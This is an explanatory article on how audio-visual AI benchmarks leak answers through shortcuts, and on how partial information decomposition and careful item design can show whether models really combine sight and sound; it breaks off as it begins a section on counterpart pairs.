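# Testing whether AI models reason across sight and sound or rely on shortcuts

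## What these benchmarks measure and how shortcuts get in

An omni-modal model, such as Google's Gemini models or Alibaba's Qwen-Omni models, is an AI model that takes text, images, video and sound together. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In the last few years, researchers have built several from ordinary videos. The questions ask about both the picture and the soundtrack, and the researchers want the score to show whether a model can combine the two.

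A correct answer does not by itself show that a model reasoned across sight and sound. The wording of the question may reveal the answer, or one channel may be enough. A channel, called a "modality" in most papers, is one kind of input: sound, moving images, still images or text. A shortcut is any pattern that yields the right answer without the evidence the question was meant to require.

### Inputs, items and scores

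Software first cuts each video into still frames, and the model gets those frames, the soundtrack, and the question as text. *EvaOmni* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,027 questions about 392 videos, took one frame per second and shrank each to 480 pixels on its longer side. Its clips last one to twelve minutes, so each gave roughly 60 to 720 frames. *OmniReasoning* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took two frames per second, up to a maximum of 512. Anything that happens between two frames is missing from the images, though its sound may still be in the soundtrack.

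An item is one benchmark question together with its media, its reference answer and any answer options. For *WorldSense* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025), 80 annotators wrote about 3,170 multiple-choice items for 1,662 clips. A program scores such items by extracting the chosen option from the model's response and comparing it with the reference answer. Accuracy is the share of items where the two match. Lin and colleagues give no credit when their program cannot find an option letter in the response, so a model that formats its answers incorrectly can score below random guessing.

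Open-ended items have no options, so the model writes its own answer, often a number. A second language model, the judge, then decides whether that answer agrees with the reference. This removes the hints that options provide, but the score also depends on the judge. Hu and colleagues had two judge models mark open-ended answers from the same two omni-modal models, and one judge gave both models accuracies several points higher than the other did.

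The chance level is the score expected from random guessing: 25% with four options, 12.5% with eight, 10% with ten, and close to zero when the model has to produce a number. A score above chance can still include lucky guesses. A model that can answer a fifth of the four-option items and guesses randomly on the rest will average 40% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25). A model can also beat chance with partial evidence. If the picture rules out two of the four options, guessing between the other two is right half the time, without any use of the sound.

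### Two items

Lin and colleagues' paper opens with a question about a ring that has a year engraved on its inner side. The model has to work out how many years lie between that date and the birth of a woman, someone's mother. A voice gives her age, and a calendar in the picture shows the date. Subtracting her age from the calendar year gives her birth year, and the answer is the difference between that and the engraved year. With invented numbers, if the calendar is for 2020, the spoken age is 60, and the engraving is 1985, then the birth year is 1960 and the answer is 25.

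The frames show the date and the engraving, which are two of the three numbers, but the birth year can't be worked out from them without the sound. The sound alone gives an age and nothing to subtract it from. Information is complementary when each channel holds part of what the answer needs and neither is enough alone. The parts don't have to be equal, and in this example the picture holds more.

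One WorldSense item, which Hu and colleagues reprint in their appendix, asks which instrument is on the right in the video. The options are guitar, cello, banjo and guzheng, a Chinese plucked zither. A guzheng is audible on the soundtrack, so a model can choose the correct answer from the sound alone, even though the question is about position. Looking at the right-hand side of the frame would presumably be enough too.

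The guzheng item is easy because the two channels carry matching content, so a model can guess one from the other. Most video has this kind of co-occurrence. *When Vision Speaks for Sound* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) gives simple examples: barking dogs produce barks, falling objects produce impacts, and speaking faces produce speech. In the training data of *Epic-Sounds* (2023), a dataset of sounds from kitchen videos, the sound label is "water" with probability 0.8 when the visible action is washing a plate. But for 31 of the dataset's 44 sound classes, guessing the sound from the visible action never gave the right class. How much co-occurrence a benchmark contains therefore depends partly on which videos its builders choose.

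Hong and colleagues state that each question in WorldSense needs both audio and video, and that removing either results in failure. They also selected clips for strong audio-visual correlation, which can work against that goal, and took some of them from MusicAVQA, an earlier set of questions about musical performances. Selecting for correlation makes sense if the aim is to avoid videos with unrelated soundtracks. But the result can easily be sights and sounds that merely occur together, and the more closely the audio and video match, the harder it is to write a question that requires both.

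A question can also need both channels without requiring much reasoning across them. One of Lin and colleagues' items asks which US state a cook comes from, which he says aloud, and what colour the tips of his tongs are, which is visible. The answer, "North Carolina; black", is two separate facts. In another item, a couple mention that they upload their "top tips" videos on Tuesdays, while text on the screen gives the dates of their Florida trip, 14 September to 7 October 2016. The question is how many of these videos will come out during the trip. The answer is three, the number of Tuesdays between those dates, and neither channel contains any part of it on its own. The technical term for information that exists only in the combination of channels is synergy.

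What must be true of a benchmark's items, and what must a builder or reader check, before a high score counts as evidence of cross-modal reasoning?

### How an item leaks

Every model gets the text of a question, and sometimes the text is enough to answer it. One WorldSense item in Hu and colleagues' appendix asks for the order of steps in testing a fuel pump. The options list the same four steps in different orders, and only one order makes sense: find out which wire is which, connect the probe, see it light up, check the flow. Another item asks for a swimmer's time at an earlier world championship, a published fact that a language model may have learned in training. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, call these knowledge-based shortcuts. Their example is a question about a refrigerator's height, which a model can answer from the usual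 dimensions of refrigerators.

A question can also describe the picture or the sound so fully that a model can infer the other. An item from Daily-Omni, another audio-visual benchmark, asks which sound accompanied two police officers at target practice on an indoor shooting range. A model can give the correct answer, gunfire, without the video or the audio, because the question describes the scene and gunfire usually accompanies target practice.

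Brown and colleagues distinguish world knowledge from statistical shortcuts, which come from regularities in the benchmark's own questions and answers. In VSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions about indoor videos, the answer to over half of the counting questions is "2". In the depth questions of CV-Bench, an image benchmark, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions where they appear. Knowledge of the world would not lead anyone to expect such patterns, but a model can learn them without access to the test, because training data from the same question generator has the same regularities.

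The third leak occurs when a model can answer from a single channel, and it takes two forms. In the first, the question only needs one channel. WorldSense has one question about whether a metal roller door is to the left or right of a woman in white, and another about how many instruments are in a video that shows two people playing the violin. Both are reasonable visual questions, and looking is the right way to answer them, but they don't belong in an audio-visual benchmark. In the second form, the question is about one channel but the other reveals the answer, as with the guzheng. *Boosting Omni-Modal Language Models* (2026) uses the term "visual leakage" for supposedly audio-visual questions that a model can answer from the picture and the question alone, which covers both forms.

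On-screen text is a special case of this, because it puts speech into the picture. If a video has burned-in subtitles, a model can read the speech without processing the sound, so Hu and colleagues excluded such videos. Explanatory videos also often print a sentence while the narrator reads it out, and one of Lin and colleagues' training items is built around this. The screen shows the words "To understand how gravity affects the flow of time", the narrator says them, and the question asks what the narrator says next. The answer, "consider the following", is only in the sound.

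Memorised test items are harder to deal with because the items themselves may have no flaws. Benchmarks and their source videos are mostly public, so a model trained on the ring video and its question could give the right number without doing any subtraction. Hu and colleagues used only videos uploaded after January 2025. They also showed a Gemini model three random frames from each candidate video and dropped the videos whose full content it could reconstruct. They rightly describe this as a heuristic, since neither the upload date nor the reconstruction establishes whether a video was in the training data.

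The last kind of shortcut does use two channels. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched a large set of questions about photographs for simple rules that predict the answer. One rule predicts "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. Another predicts "wii" when the question contains "what", "they" and "playing" and the image contains a controller. The tennis rule is almost always right, but it fails on a photograph where the question is about the sports field in the background, which is for soccer. Here one of the two inputs is the question text, but an audio-visual shortcut could work the same way. A model could answer "a goal" whenever the picture shows a goalmouth and the audio contains a crowd's roar, which would be wrong when the goalkeeper has just made a save.

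Rules like this are a problem for tests that withhold channels from a benchmark. The rule stops working without the racket or the word "sport", so accuracy drops just as it would if the model had reasoned from both. A drop in accuracy when a channel is removed shows that the channel contributed to the answer, but it may have contributed only to a shallow rule.

### Leaky items and biased models

All of these leaks are properties of the items and exist whether or not any particular model uses them. This is what Brown and colleagues mean when they write that their test "audits the data, not a model". They define an exploitable non-visual shortcut as any pattern, whatever its origin, that makes the picture redundant in a task designed to measure visual understanding.

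Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, use the word "shortcut" for a property of the model instead. Suppose a question is about the sound. A model that uses the right channel should give every possible answer the same probability whatever picture comes with that sound:

p(answer | question, sound, picture) = p(answer | question, sound, any other picture)

A model that violates this has a cross-modal shortcut. In one example, the picture shows a cello while a trumpet plays, and the model describes a cello sound and answers accordingly. Training data is one plausible source of the shortcut. *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (2024) finds that when two things often occur together in training, a model given only one of them tends to report the other.

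Ma and Lin point out that accuracy on natural clips cannot reveal whether a model relies on shortcuts, because a cello in the picture is usually the one on the soundtrack. Wen and colleagues compare this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unintended cues. As long as the cues and the right answers go together, nobody can tell from the answers alone whether they came from reasoning or from cues.

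An item can be leaky even when the model answering it is not biased. A model that locates the instrument on the right and identifies it by sight answers the guzheng item correctly without a shortcut, but a model that uses the sound alone gets the same marks. The leaky item cannot distinguish the two models, whereas a clean item can, because the biased model will tend to get it wrong. A benchmark builder can rewrite or drop a leaky item, while a biased model needs different training.

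In practice, nobody can observe a leak in an item except through a human or machine solver, which blurs the distinction a little. Hu and colleagues warn that the share of items their models answered without full input depends on which models they ran, and that a correct answer without full input proves neither that the item is flawed nor that the model exploited a shortcut. An item that today's models cannot answer from the text may also still leak, and the leak will show up when someone tests a later model that has learned the swimmer's time.

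## Deciding what information the answer must depend on

Before builders can call an item leaky, they have to decide what its answer was supposed to depend on. The usual answer, "both the sound and the picture", is too vague to distinguish Lin and colleagues' item about the cook's tongs, which requires only two separate facts, from their item about the Tuesday videos. Partial information decomposition, a method from information theory, distinguishes such items by dividing the information that two channels give about an answer into four amounts.

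### From one channel to two

Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. An answer that is equally likely to be any of four options carries two bits of uncertainty. A soundtrack that always rules out two of the four provides one bit, and a soundtrack that has nothing to do with the answer provides none. The formula is:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

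The sum runs over every combination of x and y, so mutual information is an average over many items and is not defined for a single one. A builder who wants to use the measure has to consider how often each answer occurs across a whole set of items, and with which sounds and pictures.

Let X1 be the sound, X2 the picture and Y the answer. What the two channels reveal together is I(X1,X2;Y), and the decomposition splits it like this:

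I(X1,X2;Y) = R + U1 + U2 + S

I(X1;Y) = R + U1

I(X2;Y) = R + U2

R is redundancy, the information that either channel could supply alone. U1 is the information unique to the sound, and U2 is the information unique to the picture. S is synergy, the information available only from both channels together, so it doesn't appear in either single-channel line.

Three equations can't fix four unknowns, so the split also needs a definition. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, take theirs from a 2014 paper by Nils Bertschinger and colleagues. Start from the real distribution p. Then let q range over every distribution that agrees with p on how sounds go with answers, and on how pictures go with answers, but that may pair sounds with pictures differently. Then:

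U1 = the smallest possible I_q(X1;Y|X2)

U2 = the smallest possible I_q(X2;Y|X1)

R = the largest possible value of I_q(X1;Y) − I_q(X1;Y|X2)

S = I_p(X1,X2;Y) − the smallest possible I_q(X1,X2;Y)

Here I(X1;Y|X2) is what the sound adds for someone who already has the picture.

Only the last line, synergy, uses the real pairing of sounds with pictures. R, U1 and U2 can be calculated from two separate lists, one of the benchmark's sounds with their answers and one of its pictures with their answers, without knowing which sound belongs to which picture. This is because they are optimised over every pairing that fits both lists. Synergy is the information in the real pairing minus the information in the least informative pairing that fits both lists.

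Earlier work often measured redundancy as I(X1;Y) − I(X1;Y|X2) under the real distribution. This quantity equals redundancy minus synergy (R − S), so it is negative when synergy is larger. It is zero when the two are equal, whether both are absent or they cancel out.

### Four small cases

Suppose every clip in a family shows either a dog or a cat, equally often, and the animal is always both visible and audible. The question is which animal it is. Each channel alone provides the full bit needed to answer, and the two together provide the same one bit. The only split that fits the equations without negative amounts is R = 1, with the other terms zero.

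In the second case, a lamp is red or green, a voice says "red" or "green", and all four combinations are equally common. The question is whether the voice is right. Neither the lamp nor the voice alone gives any information about the answer, so R, U1 and U2 are all zero. Together they determine it, so S = 1 bit. The answer depends only on whether two yes/no inputs differ, a pattern logicians call exclusive-or.

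The third case is AND. An alarm flashes in half the clips and independently rings in half, and the question is whether it does both. The answer is "yes" a quarter of the time, so its uncertainty is 0.81 bits. Either channel alone provides 0.31 bits, mostly because an alarm that doesn't flash, or doesn't ring, rules out "yes". To find the synergy, we pair the two lists again so that the flashing alarms are exactly the ringing ones, with "yes" as the answer for half of them. This leaves both lists unchanged, but the second channel now adds nothing to the first, and the total falls to 0.31 bits. It can't fall further, since one channel alone provides that much. So S = 0.81 − 0.31 = 0.5, R = 0.31, and neither channel has unique information.

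AND also shows that redundancy differs from co-occurrence. The flashing and the ringing are independent here, so neither helps predict the other, yet the two channels share 0.31 bits of information about the answer. Conversely, a barking dog in the background of every clip adds no redundancy if no question depends on it.

The fourth case is invented, adapted from the cook and the tongs. The cook comes from North Carolina or Texas, which only the sound reveals, and the tongs have black or red tips, which only the picture reveals. All four combinations are equally common, and each of the four options gives one of them. Either channel alone leaves two options and scores 50%. Both together score 100%, so the item needs both. But the decomposition gives U1 = 1, U2 = 1, R = 0 and S = 0. The answer includes both the state and the colour, so it fixes what the sound and the picture were. The lists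 can therefore be paired in only one way, and losing the record of the pairing would lose no information.

| Case | R | U1 | U2 | S | Best score from one channel | Best score from neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog or cat, seen and heard | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Is the voice right? (exclusive-or) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Flashing and ringing? (AND) | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
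| State and colour | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 25% |

Requiring both channels is therefore a different design goal from requiring that they be combined non-additively. In the cook item, a model can score the states using sound and the colours using vision, add the two scores for each option, and choose the highest total. Adding scores this way can't solve the lamp item. A task can also have synergy without requiring a non-additive combination. AND has half a bit of synergy, but a model will always be right if it counts one point for flashing and one for ringing and answers "yes" at two. Comparing single-channel scores with the full score can't distinguish the cook item from the lamp item. Additive projection (EMAP) exists for this reason, and it works by averaging out all interaction between channels.

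Both goals are reasonable. Many useful tasks involve taking one fact from the soundtrack and another from the screen. But success on a benchmark of such tasks is evidence that a model can use both channels, not that it reasons across them.

The cook item's zero synergy depends on Bertschinger's definition, because the three equations only require R and S to be equal there. Paul Williams and Randall Beer's original definition, from 2010, takes redundancy as the smaller of the amounts that the two channels reveal about each answer, even if they reveal different things. It would count the state and the colour as the same bit, giving R = 1 and S = 1. Readers therefore need to know which definition a paper's synergy figure uses.

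### Estimates for real datasets

We can work out the amounts by hand when the inputs are coin flips. Real photographs and recordings never repeat exactly, so nobody can count how often each one goes with each answer. Liang and colleagues therefore built two estimators. The first sorts each channel's inputs into groups of similar ones, 20 per channel in their general procedure, and then computes the amounts exactly from the resulting table. The second trains one small classifier per channel and one that takes both channels, then uses a neural network to search for the least informative pairing. Both estimators reproduce the exclusive-or and AND values exactly.

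The researchers also had three people per dataset look at both inputs and the correct answer, then rate redundancy, each kind of uniqueness, and synergy from 0 to 5. The synergy rating measured how far the two inputs together allow a prediction that neither allows alone. The number of items rated per dataset is 50 in the main text but 10 in the appendix. The researchers then rescaled the ratings so that they summed to the same total as the estimates.

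Two of the datasets pair images with questions. VQA 2.0 has questions about photographs, and its builders balanced it by giving each question two similar images with different answers. CLEVR has computer-generated questions about rendered scenes. The other two datasets include sound. AV-MNIST pairs images of handwritten digits with recordings of spoken digits, and MUStARD has 690 clips from television shows, labelled as sarcastic or not. The table shows each amount as a share of the total, with the two unique amounts added together.

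| Dataset | Method | Redundant | Unique to one channel | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 | Grouping | 12% | 13% | 75% |
| | Classifiers | 20% | 47% | 33% |
| | Human ratings | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| CLEVR | Grouping | 9% | 8% | 83% |
| | Classifiers | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| | Human ratings | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| AV-MNIST | Grouping | 8% | 85% | 7% |
| | Human ratings | 48% | 52% | 0% |
| MUStARD | Classifiers | 30% | 4% | 65% |
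| | Human ratings | 26% | 42% | 32% |

These figures should be used at most to compare shares, not to measure absolute amounts of information. The researchers kept only the yes/no questions from VQA 2.0 and CLEVR. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit, but the grouping estimates add up to 6.58 bits for VQA 2.0 and 6.19 for CLEVR. The classifiers' totals, 0.49 and 0.06 bits, are within the limit. However, a total of 0.06 bits means that the classifiers could barely answer the CLEVR questions, and the 50% share for synergy is only 0.03 bits. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a weak joint classifier makes synergy look smaller than it is, and they recommend using the estimates only to see which amount is largest.

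AV-MNIST is unusual because the human raters and the estimator disagreed. A spoken "seven" and a written "7" carry the same content, so the raters put almost half the information under redundancy. The estimator put 85% under uniqueness, nearly all of it unique to the image. It estimated that the image provides 1.07 bits about the digit and the sound only 0.13, so the two could have little information in common. A person can hear the digit, but the estimator had only the group that each recording fell into, and those groups apparently provided little information about the digit.

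For MUStARD, synergy was the largest amount in the estimate, but the raters scored information unique to the words highest. The raters also disagreed with each other. Their agreement was −0.04 for synergy and −0.08 for information unique to the words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Whether a remark is sarcastic in its wording or only with the speaker's face and tone is a matter of opinion. From picture and sound without the transcript, the estimate was still 0.20 bits for synergy, 0.14 for redundancy and almost zero for information unique to either channel.

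Raters have disagreed about VQA 2.0, even though its 100% looks unanimous. *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (Liang, Cheng et al., 2023), a companion study of human annotation, reports that one rater consistently labelled VQA 2.0 and CLEVR as mostly unique to the image, while the other two chose synergy. This disagreement isn't visible in the paper's averages for VQA 2.0, which are 4.97 out of 5 for synergy and 0 for uniqueness. But the dissenting rater has a reasonable case, because the evidence is all in the picture and the question only specifies which part of it to look at. Answering therefore counts as combining two channels only if the question is treated as a source of evidence rather than just the task.

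The companion study also tried a method that benchmark builders could copy. Instead of asking people to rate abstract amounts directly, the researchers had some people answer from one input, others from the other, and others from both, then calculated the decomposition from those answers. In another version, the same person answered from one input and then said whether the second changed their mind. In both versions, synergy was the largest amount for VQA 2.0 and CLEVR, and information unique to the words was the largest for MUStARD. Liang and colleagues recommend direct ratings for objective tasks, such as questions about images, and the change-of-mind version for subjective ones, such as sarcasm.

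### The split depends on the representation

The AV-MNIST result is partly due to lost detail. When a builder replaces recordings with 20 groups, the differences between recordings in the same group are lost, and no later calculation can recover them. But the split can also change when no detail is lost.

Liang and colleagues show this with two clouds of points on a plane, centred on opposite sides of the origin. The task is to say which cloud a point came from, and the two channels are the point's horizontal and vertical coordinates. If the clouds lie on the horizontal axis, all the information is unique to the horizontal coordinate. If they lie on a diagonal, redundancy and synergy are at their highest. The researchers then described the same points by an angle and a signed distance from the origin, which left the task and the total information unchanged. Redundancy disappeared, and the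 angle had no unique information, because without the sign of the distance it identifies a line through both clouds.

A soundtrack can likewise enter the calculation as a waveform, a transcript or the internal numbers of a speech model, and there is no reason to expect the same split from each. A synergy estimate therefore depends on both the dataset and how it is represented. The four amounts are more useful to a test builder for specifying items in advance, when the builder decides what each channel will contain, than for measuring finished items.

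### What large models do with the information

In 2026, several groups applied the decomposition to large models. Their studies mostly used the model's own answer as Y instead of the correct one, so the results describe how a model reaches its answer rather than what a benchmark requires.

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, tested 26 models that take images and text on four multiple-choice benchmarks. They ran each item once in full, once with noise in place of the image, and once with noise in place of the text. The noise carried no content, but they matched its average and spread to those of the model's usual internal values so that it wouldn't be wildly unfamiliar to the model. They then applied the classifier-style estimator to the model's answer probabilities.

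Redundancy and information unique to the image were small throughout. Synergy was high on MMBench, a test of general visual reasoning, and on POPE, which asks whether a named object is in a picture. It was lower on Reefknot, another test of whether models report things that aren't there, and on the medical benchmark PMC-VQA, where information unique to the text had a larger share. Models with more synergy were more accurate on MMBench and POPE, with rank correlations of about 0.75. The correlation was 0.36 on Reefknot, which could easily be chance, and 0.43 on PMC-VQA.

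Xiu and colleagues checked the result by removing the image. Models with more synergy lost more accuracy, with correlations of 0.81 on MMBench and 0.74 on POPE. This check is less independent of the synergy measure than it looks. By the equations, U for the image plus S equals what the image adds once the text is there. Since U for the image was close to zero, "synergy" here is nearly everything the image adds, and a model that depends on the image will naturally lose accuracy without it. In POPE, for example, finding out whether a picture contains a fork only requires looking for a fork, but the question counts as synergy because it includes the word "fork", an issue that also divided the human raters.

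Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, reached a seemingly opposite result. They studied two versions of LLaVA, an open image-and-text model, on six kinds of question about photographs. At the last layer, about 82% of the information was unique to language. Their abstract reports synergy below 2%, but their table gives between 2.5% and 11%, depending on the kind of question.

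The two studies measured different things. Wu and colleagues compared the model's internal values at the image positions with those at the question positions, layer by layer. By the last layers, the question positions contain a great deal of information from the image, so information labeled "unique to language" may have come from the image rather than the wording of the question. They also used a redundancy rule from the Williams and Beer family rather than Bertschinger's, and their totals reach 32 bits, which would require at least four billion different answers. Their percentages therefore aren't comparable with anyone else's. The broad pattern, in which visual information moves into the language positions across the layers, is plausible and was much the same in both versions of the model.

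For sight and sound, the study that matters most is by Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*. They avoid the fork problem by holding the question fixed and decomposing only what the video and the audio add to it:

I(Y; V, A | T) = U(picture) + U(sound) + R + S

V is the video, A the audio and T the text of the question. Three omni-modal models were tested on MusicAVQA, a set of questions about musical performances. The questions were divided into those mainly about the sound, those mainly about the picture, and those designed to need both. The table shows the results for the last group, with information in bits.

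| Model | U(picture) | U(sound) | R | S | Accuracy | Accuracy without sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-1.5 7B | 1.35 | 0.60 | 0.004 | 0.22 | 57.8% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.003 | 0.21 | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 1.42 | 0.65 | 0.004 | 0.32 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

Synergy makes up only 10% to 13% of the total, even though the questions are supposed to need both channels. Fang and colleagues call this a "sensory synergy bottleneck" and attribute it to the models. They also replaced the video or audio with that of other items, and the wrong video hurt performance more than the wrong audio.

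The last two columns suggest another explanation. Without the sound, the models lost only 1.6 to 4 points on the "both channels" questions, which were designed to need it. The same models lost 13 to 26 points on the questions about sound, so they do use audio when they have to. They seem able to answer many of the "both channels" questions about as well from the picture alone. If so, the low synergy is at least partly due to the questions. On the cook item, even a model that made full use of both channels and answered perfectly would show no synergy. Low synergy could therefore mean either that a model can't combine sight and sound or that the questions don't require it to.

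One small experiment suggests that the measure responds to what a question requires. Fang and colleagues kept the clip the same but replaced "Is the violin playing the high pitch?" with "Which instrument is being played?", and synergy in the later layers fell. The near-zero redundancy is harder to accept, because a violin being played in a video is generally both visible and audible, so the two channels probably share at least some information about many of the answers. The low estimate may come from the noise used to replace a missing channel, or from the estimator itself.

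### The same content in different channels

Test builders can also deliberately repeat the same information across channels. *XModBench*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), uses content that exists as sound, picture and text, such as a bark, a photograph of a barking dog and the words "dog barking". Each question presents the content in one channel and four options in another. A model might hear the bark and choose among four photographs, or see the photograph and choose among four recordings. Three channels allow six such arrangements, so 10,220 items become 61,320 questions. Some questions require more than recognition. In one, a muted video shows a tennis player hitting the ball three times, and the model has to pick the recording with three hits.

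Since the content stays the same, a model that understands it should score about equally in all six arrangements. People's scores were nearly equal, averaging 91.5% with a standard deviation of 3 points across the arrangements. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now old but was the strongest model Wang and colleagues tested, averaged 70.6% with a standard deviation of 11.7 points. It scored 88.6% when it saw a picture and chose among texts, 71.0% when it heard a sound and chose among texts, and 58.9% when it heard a sound and chose among pictures.

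Wang and colleagues compare two channels by replacing one with the other, once in the options and once in the content, while keeping everything else fixed. They then add the two changes in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell 28 points when sound replaced text in the options and 21 points when it did so in the content, for a total of −49. The total is −33 when sound replaces pictures and about −15 when pictures replace text.

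A model can score consistently across all six arrangements simply by guessing in each one. PandaGPT, an early open model, had the lowest standard deviation in the comparison, at 0.5 points, but its average was 24.7%, so it was guessing throughout. When accuracy is well above chance, the spread is good evidence about whether a model recognises the same thing by ear and by eye.

In the main test, the model never gets sound and picture as joint evidence for one answer, so the result can't show how well it combines them. In a smaller experiment, three Gemini models received both the sound and the picture and chose among texts. Compared with the picture alone, Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 2.6 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.2, and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 5.4. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that models don't fully exploit complementary signals. But a bark and a photograph of a dog both identify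 the same animal, so there is little complementary information to exploit. A model that combined them perfectly would show about the same small gain if it already recognised most of the pictures. The loss for Gemini 2.0 Flash is more telling, since a second copy of the same content shouldn't make a model worse.

A test of complementarity would split the content between the channels instead of copying it into both. In some of XModBench's items, the model must give twice the number of jumps in a clip, and the multiplier is in the question. If the multiplier appeared only on a sign in the picture and the jumps could only be heard, the model would need both channels to find the answer.

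## Writing questions that one channel cannot answer

Besides putting the multiplier on a sign, benchmark builders have several other ways to split an answer between sound and picture. They can control the wording of the question, the recordings, the wrong options or the choice of videos. Each method prevents some shortcuts but not others, so careful builders combine them.

### One channel points, the other answers

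A common method is to write questions with an anchor in one channel and a target in the other. The anchor is an event or feature that identifies a moment or a person, and the target is what the other channel reveals about that moment or person. All of AV-SpeakerBench, a set of four-option questions about people talking in videos, follows this design. *From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) reprints some of its items. One question is what the man in the blue shirt says just before he puts on a red jacket, and the options are "No man", "Good at games", "Are you sure?" and "No way". The jacket in the picture is the anchor, and the words in the sound are the target. In another item, the anchor is in the sound and the target is in the picture. The question is when the man says "I have to tell you", and the options are just before or just after he sits down or takes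 off his glasses.

To write an item like the first, a builder finds a visible event that happens only once, notes what is audible at that moment, and takes three other phrases from elsewhere in the clip as the wrong options. Because all four phrases are on the soundtrack, a model without the picture can't tell which one came before the man put on his jacket. If only "No way" were on the soundtrack, a model could answer from the sound alone. The anchor event must also be identifiable only from the picture. If the man announces that he is putting his jacket on, a model can find the moment by listening.

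Some targets are harder to confine to one channel. One AV-SpeakerBench item asks who speaks most quietly, and the options are a man with grey hair, one with a moustache, one with brown hair and one with glasses. Loudness is in the sound, but a model could also answer from the picture by choosing the man who barely moves his mouth. Suharitdamrong and colleagues tested which channel a small version of Qwen2.5-Omni relied on for different kinds of question. They blocked the flow of information from the picture or the sound to the question and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. The picture mattered most for questions about who speaks, how someone speaks and when a phrase occurs. Questions about what someone says, and about whether someone speaks after an event, drew on both channels.

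Suharitdamrong and colleagues conclude that models can solve the first three kinds of question by sight alone. The evidence is limited because they only used items that their model had answered correctly, and the model scored 42% on a benchmark where guessing gives 25%. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest, nearly half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. The result may reflect one small model more than the questions, but a benchmark builder can still use it to decide which kinds to check first.

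A question can have an anchor and a target without offering answer options. In one task from *Audio-centric Video Understanding Benchmark without Text Shortcut* (2025), the model must transcribe only the speaker with a certain visible characteristic. The score is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If a model ignores the picture and transcribes everybody, the other speakers' words count as errors. When the chosen person says 80 of the 100 words in a clip, this gives an error rate of only 25% (20 ÷ 80), but when that person says 20 of them, the rate is 400% (80 ÷ 20). The task therefore needs clips in which the chosen person says relatively little.

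Programs can find anchors, but they tend to find easy ones. *HumanVBench* (2024) includes items that ask which person on screen a voice belongs to. For a child's voice, the program chooses a video with only one child in it, and for an adult's voice, a video with only one adult of that gender. This guarantees a single correct answer and requires both channels, but a model can find the answer by classifying the voice and looking for a matching person, without checking whose lips are moving.

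### Chains of clues

Lin and colleagues' benchmark, OmniReasoningBench, uses longer chains of reasoning. Of its 1,150 items, 750 are about events in the video itself, and half of those are open-ended. One question is about a video of eight numbered exercises. The model has to use the picture to find the exercises performed on a wooden deck or a lawn, then add up the repetitions the narrator recommends for them. These exercises are box jumps, calf raises, single-leg hops and single-leg squats. The narrator recommends ten jumps, ten of one kind of calf raise and five of another, and fifteen squats, but gives no number for the hops, so the answer is 40.

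A program called OmniQA writes these questions by first cutting a video into events. A Gemini model then describes the sounds and sights of each event separately, with timestamps. A Qwen model uses these descriptions to write a question, an answer and an evidence chain. The chain lists each clue with its channel and time, and explains how the clues lead to the answer. Other models then check the answer against the descriptions, and each clue against the relevant stretch of sound or picture.

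The chain shows that an item uses both channels, but not that both are necessary. In the exercise item, the chain gives the narrator's numbers only for the four exercises that count. If the narrator recommends no numbers for the other four, a model can get 40 by adding up every recommendation on the soundtrack, without knowing where anyone is standing.

A clue can also be in the chain without affecting the answer. In the benchmark's other 400 items, the model applies something from a video to a new table, diagram or situation. One table lists three products with US sales of $1,000,000, $500,000 and $200,000. The model has to choose the one with the highest potential sales in Canada, based on what the speaker in the video says about competitors. The speaker says that some competitors do 30% of their business there, so the reference solution multiplies each figure by 0.3 and chooses the first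 product. But the first product would also be the answer at 10% or 50%. The item isn't trivial, because the table includes market estimates that favour another product, but a model that applies any fixed percentage to the US sales can answer correctly without the video.

Other chains are long but require little reasoning. A question about a fish tank begins with yellow water that absorbs blue light and harms corals, then asks who overfed the fish and what colour the frogfish is. The answer, "His sister; bright yellow", is two separate facts, like the cook's state and the colour of his tongs, and neither requires the science.

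In one of Lin and colleagues' better designs, the model must put four events in order, two of them spoken and two visible. Four events have 24 possible orders. The sound alone shows which phrase comes first, which leaves 12, and the picture alone also leaves 12 by showing which scene comes first. Together they leave six, because neither shows how the two sequences fit together. To choose among those six, the model needs to place sights and sounds on the same timeline. The benefit disappears if the wrong options put the two phrases or the two scenes in the wrong order, because the model can then rule them out with one channel.

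A writer can catch most of these faults by changing one clue at a time and working out the answer again. In the sales question, every plausible percentage gives the same product, so the percentage isn't needed to answer it.

### Counterpart pairs

A counterpart pair is two items that share one input, differ in another and have different answers. A writer can make one by changing a clue in an existing item so that the answer changes. The method became well known through questions about photographs.

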